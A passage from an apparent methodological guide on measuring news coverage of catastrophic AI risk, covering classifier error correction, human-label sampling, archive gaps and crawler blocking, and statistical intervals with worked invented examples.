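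An embedding search for "AI could cause human extinction" might find a warning about machines that "nobody could switch off", even if the warning contained none of the catastrophe terms in a dictionary. It is harder to know which relevant articles the search misses. GPT-4o-mini rejected 4% to 20% of the retrieved articles, depending on the topic, but that is the model's own estimate of false hits and doesn't cover missed articles.

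To choose an embedding model, Ghomi and Hurtado had a research assistant label 443 random articles by topic. A random sample of that size works for subjects as common as employment or energy, but in the hypothetical month, where 0.3% of stories are about catastrophic AI risk, it would contain about one such story.

They also ran the scoring twice. The correlation between the two runs was 0.8 to 0.9 for single articles and 0.98 to 0.99 for monthly averages. The monthly figure is higher because random errors largely cancel out over thousands of articles. Averaging doesn't remove errors that mostly go in one direction.

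The final indicator multiplies the average uncertainty in a topic's articles by the topic's share of coverage. Articles on geopolitics expressed about as much uncertainty in 2016 as in 2022, but their share of coverage roughly tripled after Russia invaded Ukraine. A series that tracked only how alarming the average AI-risk story was could miss a similar surge in coverage, so the number of stories and their tone should be separate series.

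Language models can also work directly in many languages. *Measuring geoeconomic tension*, by Ioannou, Prioriello and Durrani, applies them to local-language newspapers to build an index for the euro area. A series on AI risk could use the same approach to avoid GDELT's dependence on machine translation, but it would need human labels in each language.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

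The stories that a classifier flags are a mixture of correct and false hits:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.98, and the flagged share rises from 3% one year to 6% the next.

| | First year | Second year |
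|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Calculation | (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.88 | (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ 0.88 |
| True share | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Precision | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Coverage rose fourfold, but the chart of flagged stories shows it only doubling because false hits add about 2 percentage points in both years.

Precision doubled even though the classifier didn't change, because a larger fraction of the stories were relevant. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common the subject is, so they can stay the same when coverage grows.

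The correction also shows why a classifier that works well on one subject may not work well on another. With the error rates from Iacoviello and Tong's audit, a flagged share of 26% implies a true share of about 25%, because the false hits and misses nearly cancel out. If the true share were only 1%, the same error rates would produce a flagged share of 6.5%, and 87% of the flagged stories would be false hits.

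For rare subjects, a small error in specificity can badly distort the estimate. If specificity in the example were 0.975 instead of 0.98, the true shares would be 0.6% and 4.0%, a sevenfold rise. Estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within half a percentage point requires labels for about 3,000 irrelevant stories. The keyword filter reduces this distortion because relevant stories make up a larger share of the candidates than of the whole newspaper.

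### When the error rates change

The formula gives the right answer only if the error rates apply to the period being measured. Suppose the true share stays at 1.1%, but specificity falls from 0.98 to 0.96 because the classifier mislabels a new kind of product announcement as a warning. The flagged share rises from 3% to 5%. Correcting it with the old specificity gives an estimated true share of 3.4%, so coverage seems to have tripled even though the true share is unchanged.

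Measuring the error rates separately in each period solves this in principle, but each estimate brings its own uncertainty. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) explains that corrections based on estimated error rates need further assumptions to produce valid confidence intervals. Ignoring the errors is worse. In their simulation, a regression used labels from a model that was correct for 90% of documents, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

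More data makes this problem worse. If a classifier flags 6% of 30,000 stories, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 5.7% to 6.3%. With ten times as many stories, the interval would be narrower but still centred on the same wrong number.

### Combining human and model labels

A better approach uses a random sample of human labels to measure the net effect of the model's errors and subtracts it. Egami and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a closely related method that makes no assumptions about the model. For a share, the basic calculation is

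estimated share = model's share among all candidates + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Each label is 1 for a relevant story and 0 for any other. Suppose a year has 30,000 AI stories and the model flags 1,800 of them, or 6%. People then label a random 600.

| | Humans: relevant | Humans: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 28 | 10 |
| Model does not flag | 4 | 558 |

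The model made 10 false hits and 4 misses in the sample, so it flagged 6 stories too many, or 1% of 600. The estimate is 6% − 1% = 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.8% to 6.2%. The human labels alone would give 5.3%, with a wider interval of 3.5% to 7.1%. Combining the model with the human sample makes the estimate more precise and removes the model's bias. A worse model would give a wider interval, but still a valid one if the sample is large enough.

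*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula that multiplies every model label by a number, λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the model, and setting it to 1 gives the calculation above. Any fixed value leaves the estimate unbiased, and a well-chosen value makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone.

Carlson and Dell cite a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

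effective sample = n × N ÷ [n + (N − n) × (1 − r²)]

n is the number of stories with human labels, N is the total number of candidate stories, and r is the correlation between human and model labels. In the example r is 0.79, so the 600 human labels combined with the model's labels give about the same precision as 1,550 human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package for this kind of planning.

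### Choosing which stories to label

A simple random sample spends most of the readers' time on stories that are obviously irrelevant. Egami and colleagues' method allows readers to label some kinds of story more often than others, provided that the researcher knows each story's chance of selection and that no story's chance is zero. It corrects each model label as follows:

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) ÷ chance of selection

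For stories that nobody read, the corrected label is just the model's label.

Suppose readers label 150 of the 1,800 flagged stories and 450 of the other 28,200. Each flagged story in the sample represents 12 stories, and each unflagged one represents about 63. If the readers find 40 false hits and 3 misses, the estimated total is

1,800 − (40 × 12) + (3 × 62.7) = 1,508

The 95% interval is plus or minus about 250 stories, compared with about 370 for the simple random sample of 600. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from stories the model missed, since finding one more in the sample would add 63 to the estimate. Carlson and Dell suggest concentrating the sample on stories that are hard for the model to classify, which can be identified by its confidence scores, for example, or on stories whose embeddings are close to a description of the subject.

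Carlson and Dell warn against two common shortcuts. One is to label only the stories that match a keyword search but apply the results to the whole collection, which leaves errors outside the search unmeasured. The other is to label stories from one period and apply the results to another. If people label only stories that passed the AI list, the estimate applies only to those stories.

Readers shouldn't skip difficult stories either, because that would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. If some pages are unreadable, Carlson and Dell recommend using a set procedure to remove all such pages from the collection, not just from the human sample. The series then describes only readable pages.

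The correction assumes that the human labels are right. If coders tend to mistake articles about present-day AI harms for articles about extinction, the corrected series will contain the same error. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method to imperfect labels, but a simpler first step is to have two careful coders discuss their disagreements.

Carlson and Dell recommend starting with a couple of hundred labels for a yes-or-no question and prioritizing their quality over their quantity. In their politics test, about 100 human labels in a sample of 2,078 articles gave an estimate close to the one from labelling every article, though with a wide interval. Stories about catastrophic AI risk are much rarer than stories about politics, so a yearly series will probably need several hundred labels a year.

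They applied their version of the method to the index of economic policy uncertainty for 1985 to 2010. The confidence intervals became much wider, and the uncorrected index was slightly too low in many years. The keyword index of geopolitical risk was substantially too low, which fits the rise from 3.3% to 5.1% that Iacoviello and Tong calculated.

The newest months remain a problem because readers can't label stories before they are published. Until readers have labelled a new sample, anyone updating a series every week has to assume that the latest classification errors resemble earlier ones.

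### Dictionary or model?

Anyone can read a dictionary's list of terms and see why a story matched, and it always gives the same result on the same text. A dictionary also works inside archives such as Media Cloud and Factiva, which can return counts without giving the researcher the articles. Iacoviello and Tong acknowledge that a language model is less transparent, since readers can inspect its prompt and its results but not how it reached them.

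A keyword dictionary can't distinguish stories about extinction from stories that mention it in passing, and its mistakes change with journalists' vocabulary. A model can apply most of the coding rule, including the condition that the danger must be the main subject. In Carlson and Dell's two tests, the trained model beat the keywords by about 15 percentage points.

Companies often withdraw old versions of commercial models, so a researcher who tries to extend a series two years later may find that the model is no longer available. Saving every score along with the prompt and exact model version preserves the published series but doesn't help to extend it. Researchers can avoid the problem by using an open model such as ModernBERT and keeping a copy. They can also rescore the whole series with a new model. At Iacoviello and Tong's price of about $0.0001 an article, ten years of candidates,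 at 30,000 a year, would cost around $30. Carlson and Dell expect the old and new estimates to differ only in precision if each version has a proper human-labeled sample.

Agreement between several models can't replace human labels, because leading models tend to make mistakes on the same items. Carlson and Dell found this in news classification too, and the overlap was strongest among commercial models. For example, three models could all mistake the same kind of film review for a warning about AI.

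A model's training data may also cover events that happened after an article appeared. The model might rate a brief 2015 report about a new AI laboratory as more ominous than readers found it at the time, because the training data included later warnings from the people who ran the laboratory. Telling the model to use only the text should help, but it can't guarantee that later events won't affect the rating. Human coders have hindsight too, so the codebook should tell them to judge each story by what it contains. The model's hindsight doesn't harm the statistical correction as long as the human sample covers the same period, but it is a problem if a researcher uses the model's accuracy on old articles to predict its accuracy on new ones.

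Better models will reduce these errors, but Carlson and Dell argue that researchers will still need human labels to check that the instructions describe what they want to measure. When two coders disagree about a hard case, they reveal a gap in the codebook that the researcher might never notice if a model simply applied one reading.

Correction with human labels works for dictionaries as well as for language models, so the two methods are only partly alternatives. If the full text isn't available, a dictionary with precision and recall measured in each period is the practical option. If it is available, a wide filter, a model and a random sample of stories labelled by people should give a better estimate. Publishing a dictionary series alongside that estimate takes little extra work, and Iacoviello and Tong do this on their data page, *AI-GPR Index*. Where the two series diverge, reading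 a few dozen stories from those months will usually show which one is wrong.

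## How archives change over time

A classifier can label only the stories in an archive. An archive's contents change when crawlers fail, publishers block them or contracts end, so the number of AI risk stories it contains can rise or fall even if newspapers' coverage stays the same.

### GDELT's missing weeks

GDELT adds articles to its Global Knowledge Graph in files that each cover 15 minutes. Klimin reports that 1,665 consecutive files are missing, from 18:00 UTC on 14 June 2025 to 02:00 on 2 July, a little over 17 days. Klimin presumes that a Google Cloud failure on 12 June caused the gap but doesn't establish this.

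The missing files cover more than 16 of the 30 days in June 2025, so a monthly count from the Knowledge Graph would put coverage of any subject at about 46% of its normal level. The outage may also have affected GDELT's article search, and users can check for this in the "norm" column for those dates.

Klimin tried to fill the gap with pages saved by Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. Klimin estimated the size of each missing file by averaging the article counts of files for the same weekday and time in the surrounding weeks. For example, the three available files for Mondays at 12:00 held 1,291, 1,070 and 1,061 articles, so each missing one probably held about 1,141. Together, the missing files held an estimated 2.07 million articles. Klimin recovered 281,620 of them, or 13.6% overall and 14.3% for the more frequent sources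 that Klimin set out to recover.

Klimin supplies a weight for each source and day because recovery was too uneven to correct by multiplying all the recovered articles by seven. Only 4,301 of the 12,459 sources appear in the reconstruction, and the daily recovery rate ranges from 9% to 17%, apart from 38% on the first, partial day. If GDELT would normally have held 200 articles from a newspaper and Klimin recovered 20, each one counts as 10. If Klimin recovered none, the weight is undefined, and replacing it with zero would treat the newspaper as having published nothing. Sources with no recovered articles normally supply 16% of the articles from the group Klimin targeted, and weighting can't correct for their absence. Klimin says the dataset doesn't support exhaustive counts.

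Shares calculated from the reconstruction are risky too. About 28% of its theme labels would have to change to match the mix in the week before or the week after the gap, while the figure is 7.5% when those two weeks are compared with each other. Giving each source the same weight hardly shrinks the difference. A theme's share could therefore jump on 14 June because the method changed. For a series on catastrophic AI risk, it is safer to leave these days blank and use the reconstruction only to check whether a major story broke during them.

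### Media Cloud's growth and decline

Media Cloud's total volume rose rapidly in 2013, when the project began collecting from the European News Monitor's sources, and again in 2017, when it added a large batch of sites from the ABYZ directory. The raw count of stories on almost any subject would have risen too.

Bermejo and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the decline since 2022: stricter controls on copying since the arrival of generative AI, and the disappearance of RSS feeds. Media Cloud tracks almost 150,000 feed addresses, but only about half return valid data. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that large newspapers began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2023. That was too late to have started the decline, though it may have contributed later.

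The rebuilding of Media Cloud created a different problem for searches made between December 2023 and September 2025. The team reprocessed the old stories from newest to oldest, so a search in early 2024 could have returned plenty of stories from the previous year and few or none from a decade earlier. Coverage of AI risk would have seemed to begin suddenly. The date of the search is therefore the first thing to check in a Media Cloud chart from this period.

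The team also re-extracted titles, dates and languages with newer programs. As a result, a story could move to another month or match a query it hadn't matched before. Someone extending a series that began in the old system should rerun the whole period rather than attach new months to the old figures.

### Commercial archives revise their past

Dow Jones updates Factiva's past holdings as well as adding new articles, so Reyes states that the articles for the AI Uncertainty Index were retrieved in January 2026. The same search a year later could give a different index value for 2016.

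An archive can gain or lose years of a publication in one day when a contract begins or expires. Source lists don't always show these changes. In Nexis Uni, for example, stories from the Interfax News Agency stopped at the end of 2010, but a content list from September 2018 described the agency as available to the present. A researcher who relied on the list would have mistaken the missing stories for a lack of coverage.

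Court rulings can also lead publishers to remove articles from archives. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelance writers' copyright by putting their articles into databases such as LexisNexis without permission. Publishers then removed many freelance articles, mostly from the years before their contracts covered electronic rights. A search for 1980s essays on intelligent machines could therefore have found more in 2000 than in 2002. Opinion pages and book reviews probably lost the most, because freelancers write much of their text. A series that starts in 2010 should be largely unaffected.

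### News sites that block crawlers

Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages they may copy. Many crawlers obey it, but they can ignore it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) uses old copies of these files to track the rules over time at more than 3,000 news sites that a media-rating organisation considered reliable.

| Date | Sites barring at least one AI crawler | Sites barring Common Crawl's crawler |
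|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 23% | 4.8% |
| January 2024 | 50% | 32.8% |
| May 2025 | Nearly 60% | 48.3% |

Only about 9% of the misinformation sites in the same study blocked any AI crawler. An archive that follows these rules will therefore contain a growing proportion of unreliable sites, even if its total number of stories stays the same.

Large newspapers are also more likely to block crawlers. Zhao and Berman found that about 75% of 30 large newspaper sites had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, compared with under 60% of the 500 largest news sites. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024. If an archive regained their stories, its counts would rise even if coverage hadn't changed.

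These figures measure sites' requests to crawlers, and most of those requests name particular crawlers. A rule against OpenAI's GPTBot doesn't apply to Media Cloud or GDELT. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the share of pages barring Google's search crawler stayed flat from 2023 to 2025 while the share barring GPTBot rose, so publishers were mainly acting against AI companies. Of the three open databases, Common Crawl News is the most at risk from these restrictions, because AI developers train models on Common Crawl's data.

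Newer blocking methods could affect the other archives as well. Reuters and *Time* now block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers, according to Southern's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026). A site that mistook a research archive for an AI company could block it without naming it. Some sites also refuse requests without saying so in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested the homepages of 2,877 reliable sites under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and about a quarter appeared to block the request. Fewer than half of the sites that refused two of Anthropic's crawlers had robots.txt rules against both, so a researcher can't tell from those files which outlets an archive has lost.

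Blocks normally affect only new stories, but publishers have also tried to remove old ones. In June 2026 the trade group Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop copying its members' sites and remove protected material from existing datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*). If Common Crawl complied, a search for stories from 2019 could return fewer results in 2027 than it does now.

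The Wayback Machine, the usual place to look for lost pages, has also had problems. *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* (Deck and Tameez, 2025) reports that snapshots of 100 news homepages fell by 87% between May and October 2025. Gizmodo gives the totals as 1.2 million from January to mid-May and 148,628 from then until October. The Wayback Machine's director attributed the fall to a breakdown in some archiving projects. GDELT's outage came during this slump, and 91% of the articles that Klimin recovered were from the Wayback Machine. The homepage figures don't show how many articles the Wayback Machine failed to save, but they are a warning that the main archive and its backup can fail in the same month.

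Publishers have begun blocking the Internet Archive too, and one company's decision can affect hundreds of papers. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that USA Today Co. owned 87% of the blocking sites in one survey but 18% of the sites on the survey's original list. By May 2026, more than 340 local American news sites were restricting the Internet Archive's access, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*.

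### Why the timing is awkward for AI risk

OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, less than three months after the extinction statement, and by January 2024 about a third of reliable news sites had blocked Common Crawl's crawler. If a series from Common Crawl News levels off in late 2023, the cause could be less interest among editors or fewer newspapers in the archive.

The two trends may also share a cause. A newspaper worried about AI companies may both write more about AI and block those companies' crawlers. If so, the archive would tend to lose the outlets with the most stories on the subject. This is a guess, but it's a reason not to treat the missing outlets as a random sample. Blocking would also remove stories about a subject such as earthquakes, but there would be no reason to expect the outlets that blocked crawlers to cover earthquakes more or less than others do.

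### Why a share doesn't repair uneven losses

Dividing the number of hits by the total number of stories corrects for lost stories only if the archive loses the same proportion of each. In the following invented example, large newspapers write more about AI risk than other outlets do.

| Situation | Large newspapers in the archive | Other outlets in the archive | Share in the archive |
|---|---|---|---|
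| Nothing missing | 80 of 10,000 stories | 80 of 40,000 | 0.32% |
| Half of the large papers' stories missing | 40 of 5,000 | 80 of 40,000 | 0.27% |
| All of the large papers' stories missing | None | 80 of 40,000 | 0.20% |
| Large papers missing, and coverage doubles everywhere | None | 160 of 40,000 | 0.40% |

In the last row, the true share has doubled to 0.64%, but the archive's share has risen only from 0.32% to 0.40%. A chart of the archive's share would therefore show 25% growth instead of 100%.

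The relationship is

archive's share = true share × (fraction of relevant stories kept ÷ fraction of all stories kept)

When the large papers disappear, the archive keeps 80% of all stories but only 50% of the relevant ones, so the relevant share falls from 0.32% to the 0.20% in the table (0.32% × 0.5 ÷ 0.8). If the archive had instead lost a random fifth of each outlet's stories, it would have kept about 80% of both, and the share would have stayed at 0.32% on average.

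Losses can also be uneven within one newspaper. Suppose it publishes 1,000 stories a month, 11 of them about AI risk, and puts 400 behind a paywall, including 8 of the 11. In an archive limited to free stories, the share about AI risk would be 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%, instead of 1.1%. If an archive instead saved only the headline and first paragraph of each paywalled story, the newspaper's total would stay at 1,000 but recall would fall, as it does with Nexis Uni's abstracts of the *Wall Street Journal*.

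### Finding the breaks

The first check is to plot each outlet's total weekly story count, without any search terms. A crawler failure usually appears as a sudden drop. Combining the outlets can hide such drops, because the archive may lose stories from one newspaper just as it adds another. A fall of more than half from an outlet's usual level is worth investigating, though smaller falls matter for outlets that write a lot about AI.

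An archive's count for an outlet may fall because the outlet published less, so the researcher needs a list of its stories from another source. The *New York Times* Archive API provides one for that newspaper. For other outlets, a few days of stories from their own websites or printed pages may be enough. If a newspaper listed 150 stories on a day when the archive has 20, the archive is missing most of them.

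The second check uses placebo terms, which are words unrelated to AI risk whose true frequency should stay about the same. A very common word such as "Tuesday" can reveal a general loss of text, such as when an archive saves only first paragraphs. To detect a loss that affects AI stories in particular, the terms should come from similar parts of the newspaper. "Astronomers" and "geneticists" might work for science pages. More than one term is needed because an event such as a solar eclipse would raise the count for "astronomers".

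Suppose hits for AI risk rise from 120 one year to 150 the next, while hits for a group of placebo terms fall from 600 to 420. Chance alone would rarely cause a 30% fall from 600, so the archive has probably lost science reporting. If it lost AI stories at the same rate, the adjusted count for the second year is 214 (150 ÷ 0.7), and coverage of AI risk actually rose by 79%. That assumption is very uncertain, so the figure is more useful for showing how serious the problem might be than as a published correction.

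A third check is to repeat an old query with the same terms, outlets and dates. *On the Replicability of Data Collection Using Online News Databases* reports that the total number of BBC stories varied by 1.8% across repeated Nexis Uni searches. A difference of 1% or 2% may mean little, but one of 20% needs an explanation. The comparison should be by outlet and year, because a newspaper added in 2012 and another removed in 2020 could leave the overall total unchanged.

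For AI risk, the most useful test is to compare a crawled archive, such as Media Cloud, with a licensed one, such as Factiva. Media Cloud can lose a newspaper when the publisher blocks crawlers, and Factiva can lose one when a contract expires, so the two are unlikely to lose the same newspaper in the same week. The researcher divides each outlet's monthly total in Media Cloud by its total in Factiva, starting in 2021. If the ratio is steady through the second half of 2023, blocking probably had little effect on Media Cloud's collection of that outlet's stories. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in October, the Media Cloud figures after that month need replacing. The test doesn't work for online-only sites that Factiva doesn't hold.

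### Repairing the series

The simplest repair is to limit the fixed panel described earlier to outlets that pass these checks for the whole period, rather than relying only on the archive's source list. However, excluding every outlet that ever blocked a crawler could leave newspapers with unusually little interest in AI. A researcher can test for this by comparing the share of stories about AI risk in the excluded and remaining outlets in the years before the blocks. If the share was twice as large in the excluded newspapers, the remaining panel represents a different part of the press, and it would be better to get the excluded papers from another archive.

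Gaps should appear as missing values. Suppose GDELT had 10 hits on each of the 13 complete days in June before the outage. The average for those days is 10, but the monthly average drops to 4.3 if a program enters zero for the other 17 days. Programs often do this when they combine files, because a date with no file looks the same as a date with no hits. The total number of stories for that date distinguishes the two, as it does for an outlet with no hits.

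Averaging the remaining days means assuming that the missing days were similar. That may be reasonable for one missing weekend, but not if a major warning about AI came out during the gap. In that case, the month should stay blank on the chart.

If no archive covers the whole period, a researcher can splice two that overlap. Suppose the first covers 2012 to 2022 and the second starts in 2020. For the same ten newspapers from 2020 to 2022, AI risk averages 0.20% of coverage in the first archive and 0.25% in the second. Multiplying the first archive's pre-2020 shares by 1.25 puts them on the second archive's scale.

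This works only if the ratio is about the same in each year of the overlap. If it rises from 1.1 to 1.4, no single factor will join the archives properly. The overlap also needs enough hits, because with 100 in each archive, the ratio could easily be off by 14% through chance. The error is smaller when both archives hold many of the same stories. Late 2023 is a poor choice of overlap for a crawled archive, because the factor would include the effect of the new blocks and wrongly apply it to earlier years.

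The outlets have to match as well. El Ouadi and Beskow found few domains that appear in both GDELT and Common Crawl News, so a ratio between the two whole archives would mostly compare different newspapers. Matching outlets by name may not be enough, since Factiva and Nexis Uni both list the Chinese news agency Xinhua but hold different Xinhua publications.

### Saving what the search returned

Saving the list of stories a search returns, not just the total, lets a researcher see how an archive has changed. Suppose a search returned 1,000 stories in 2024 and 1,000 again in 2026, but 150 of the original stories had gone and 150 others had replaced them. The researcher could discover this only by comparing the two lists, and could then check whether the missing stories came from one newspaper or one month.

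Media Cloud's identifier for a story changes if the story's web address changes, and many addresses stop working over time. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a study of 27.3 million addresses saved since 1996, about 65% of which no longer worked in 2023. The list should therefore include each story's title, outlet and publication date as well as its address and identifier, so that someone can look for it in another archive. Keeping a copy of the text is even better, if the licence allows it.

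The file should also record the exact query, the archive's name, the list of outlets, each outlet's total number of stories and the date of the search. Anyone updating the series should search the last year or two again along with the new months. If the counts for the old months have changed more than they usually do, the new counts aren't yet comparable with the published series.

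## A worked example from raw hits to a corrected series

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher compares a quiet month with a busy one two years later, using the same query in the same archive.

| Step | First month | Second month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hits | 200 | 1,800 | 9.0-fold |
| Share of all stories in the archive | 200 ÷ 100,000 = 0.20% | 1,800 ÷ 150,000 = 1.20% | 6.0-fold |
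| Share in a fixed panel | 160 ÷ 80,000 = 0.20% | 1,040 ÷ 80,000 = 1.30% | 6.5-fold |
| Same panel, copies merged | 128 ÷ 64,000 = 0.20% | 520 ÷ 64,000 = 0.81% | 4.1-fold |
| Corrected for precision and recall | 128 × 0.50 ÷ 0.64 = 100 stories, or 0.16% | 520 × 0.80 ÷ 0.80 = 520 stories, or 0.81% | 5.2-fold |

### What each step changes

The archive grew by half between the two months, so hits would have risen by half even if AI risk had kept the same share of the news. Dividing by all stories removes that growth. The panel published 80,000 stories in both months, so all the growth came from outlets outside it, which went from 20,000 stories to 70,000. If the same newspapers had published more, the extra hits would have been a real increase in coverage, and dividing would have measured AI risk's share of the news rather than corrected an error.

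Restricting the count to the panel raises the growth from 6.0-fold to 6.5-fold. The outside outlets had 40 hits in the first month (0.20% of their stories) and 760 in the second (1.09%). That percentage grew less than the panel's, and the outside outlets made up far more of the archive in the second month.

Merging copies has the largest effect after the first division. Surplus copies made up 20% of the panel's stories in both months, but among the hits they rose from 20% (32 of 160) to 50% (520 of 1,040), as they might if dozens of papers ran the same agency report of a warning. Merging changes the measure from how much matching text the panel published (the 6.5-fold figure) to how many different stories that text contained (the 4.1-fold figure), rather than correcting an error.

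The last step does fix errors. In the first month, 64 of the 128 hits were relevant, and the search missed another 36 relevant stories. In the second month, it returned 104 irrelevant stories and missed 104 relevant ones, so the errors cancelled out. *Utilizing a Transparency-driven Environment toward Trusted Automatic Genre Classification* (Bilgin, Hollink and colleagues, 2018) applies the same formula to counts of article types in Dutch newspapers, but uses the same precision and recall for each type in every year. Using the same precision and recall for both months here would leave the growth at 4.1-fold, because both counts would change by the same factor.

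A researcher interested in circulation would skip the merging and apply the last step to the panel's 160 and 1,040 hits. If the error rates were the same for copies, that would give 125 and 1,040 relevant publications, an 8.3-fold rise. They would probably differ, because one widely reprinted story can make up a large part of the hits, so the researcher would need to measure the error rates on the unmerged stories.

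The choice of denominator can also change what the series measures. Buliskeria, Baxa and Šestořád (2024) found that long-term trends in indexes of economic policy uncertainty for Germany, France and the United Kingdom became less pronounced when they divided by news on economic policy instead of all news. Suppose the panel had 2,000 different stories about AI in the first month and 8,000 in the second. Catastrophic risk would then account for 5% of AI coverage in the first month and 6.5% in the second, a rise of less than a third. Most of the 5.2-fold rise would have come from the growth of AI news overall.

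### An interval for the growth

The 5.2-fold figure leaves out uncertainty in precision and recall. Suppose people label 100 hits from each month to estimate precision, and find that 50 are relevant in the first month and 80 in the second. With recall held fixed, the ordinary 95% intervals are 80 to 120 relevant stories in the first month and 469 to 571 in the second.

To get an interval for the growth, the researcher combines the relative errors of the two precision estimates. The standard error of precision is 0.05 in the first month (10% of 0.50) and 0.04 in the second (5% of 0.80). The combined relative error is √(0.10² + 0.05²), or about 11%, which gives an interval of 4.2-fold to 6.5-fold.

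This interval is wider than it needs to be, because the researcher has already labelled 100 of the first month's 128 hits. Allowing for the fraction of hits labelled in each month narrows it to between 4.6 and 5.9. At two minutes a story, labelling the remaining 28 would take under an hour and leave no sampling error in the first month's precision.

Recall is the larger problem, so further effort should go there. If the estimates of 0.64 and 0.80 each came from 50 relevant stories published around the month in question, the interval would widen to between 3.9 and 6.9. With 200 test stories for each period, it would be about 4.4 to 6.2.

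All these intervals exclude a ninefold rise in the number of different stories. The widest one includes both the corrected figure of 5.2 and the uncorrected 4.1.

They also assume that the labels are right. In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty*, Keith, Teichmann and colleagues (2020) re-examined the articles that people had labelled for the economic policy uncertainty index. Only 16% had labels from more than one person, and pairs of labels on those articles agreed 80% of the time. Keith and colleagues found some evidence that the articles themselves were ambiguous. If a second careful coder accepted 60 of the first month's 100 hits instead of 50, and the other figures stayed the same, the growth would fall from 5.2-fold to 4.3-fold. Reporting both growth figures is more informative than reporting their average, which would hide the disagreement.

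### Resampling whole outlets

If the researcher only wants to describe these newspapers, the main errors to include are the sampling errors in precision and recall. If the panel is meant to represent the press as a whole, the result also depends on which newspapers happen to be in it.

The bootstrap estimates this second uncertainty. For a panel of ten newspapers, a program draws ten at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the growth using both months' counts from each newspaper drawn, then repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

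The program should draw newspapers rather than individual stories because stories from one newspaper aren't independent. An editor who hires an AI reporter may add 40 stories at once. Suppose one newspaper published 30 of the 100 relevant stories in the first month and 200 of the 520 in the second. The other nine grew only 4.6-fold, from 70 to 320. Drawing individual stories would hide how much the result depends on that one newspaper. If the program draws sets of ten newspapers instead, about 35% of the sets will leave it out, and the interval will reflect that dependence.

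*Conflict or Strategy?* (Sobhy, 2026) shows how much the method can matter. It compares how headlines from 25 French-language outlets portrayed two political parties. Resampling the outlets in nine groups produced intervals between 0.85 and 7.17 times as wide as the ordinary ones. In the most extreme case, an apparently clear difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

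Sobhy acknowledges that nine groups is a small number. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, explain that standard tests detect differences too often when there are only about 5 to 30 groups. In their simulations, tests designed to give false alarms 5% of the time could give them 10% of the time. They recommend a form of the bootstrap called the bootstrap-t, which divides each draw's deviation from the original result by that draw's standard error. A panel of ten newspapers also needs this kind of adjustment.

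Newspapers aren't fully independent of each other either. *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) describes how outlets may change their coverage when they see a story become prominent elsewhere. Resampling outlets can't measure the effect of a wave of coverage that reached all of them, because every resample contains it.

One bootstrap can include the error rates as well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a study of scientific peer review, and the same procedure would work for news:

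1. Draw a new set of outlets and count their hits in each month.
2. Draw a new precision and recall for each month, based on the number of stories people labelled.
3. Apply the correction and record the growth.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

Redrawing the labelled hits doesn't work if all of them are relevant, because every redraw will give a precision of exactly 1. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, met a similar problem when they counted Texas police crash reports that mentioned a pregnancy. Their labelled sample contained no false positives, so they drew the error rate from a probability distribution that allowed for a few. For 100 relevant hits out of 100, the equivalent is a beta distribution with parameters 100.5 and 0.5, which gives values slightly below 1.

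Rafe and Das also applied a single estimate of what their keyword screen missed to all nine years, because estimates for single years rested on a handful of cases and varied severalfold. They could defend this because police officers describe pregnancy in much the same way every year, but journalists' vocabulary for AI risk has changed too much for one estimate to cover a decade.

### Why daily counts are so uneven

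The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that stories appear independently at a constant average rate. Its variance equals its mean. The invented second month has 520 stories, or about 17 a day, so the standard deviation would be about 4 and nearly every day would have between 9 and 25 stories.

Real news is much less even because one event makes many newsrooms write on the same day, and their stories lead to reactions and follow-ups. *Stochastics of News Article Propagation* (Wang, Madugula and Thavamani, 2026), a student project, counted articles about the 2017 Las Vegas shooting in Common Crawl News. It found 2,702 over 91 days, about 30 a day on average, but 489 appeared on the first day. Of the four models it tried, a Poisson model with a constant rate fitted worst. The best model combined a burst that faded quickly with a rate that depended on the previous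 day's count.

Five of the 91 days had no articles, which would be practically impossible at a constant rate of 30 a day. However, Wang and colleagues entered zero for dates missing from the data, so some of those days could be gaps in the archive.

A negative binomial model allows for more variation. Its variance is

mean + mean² ÷ k

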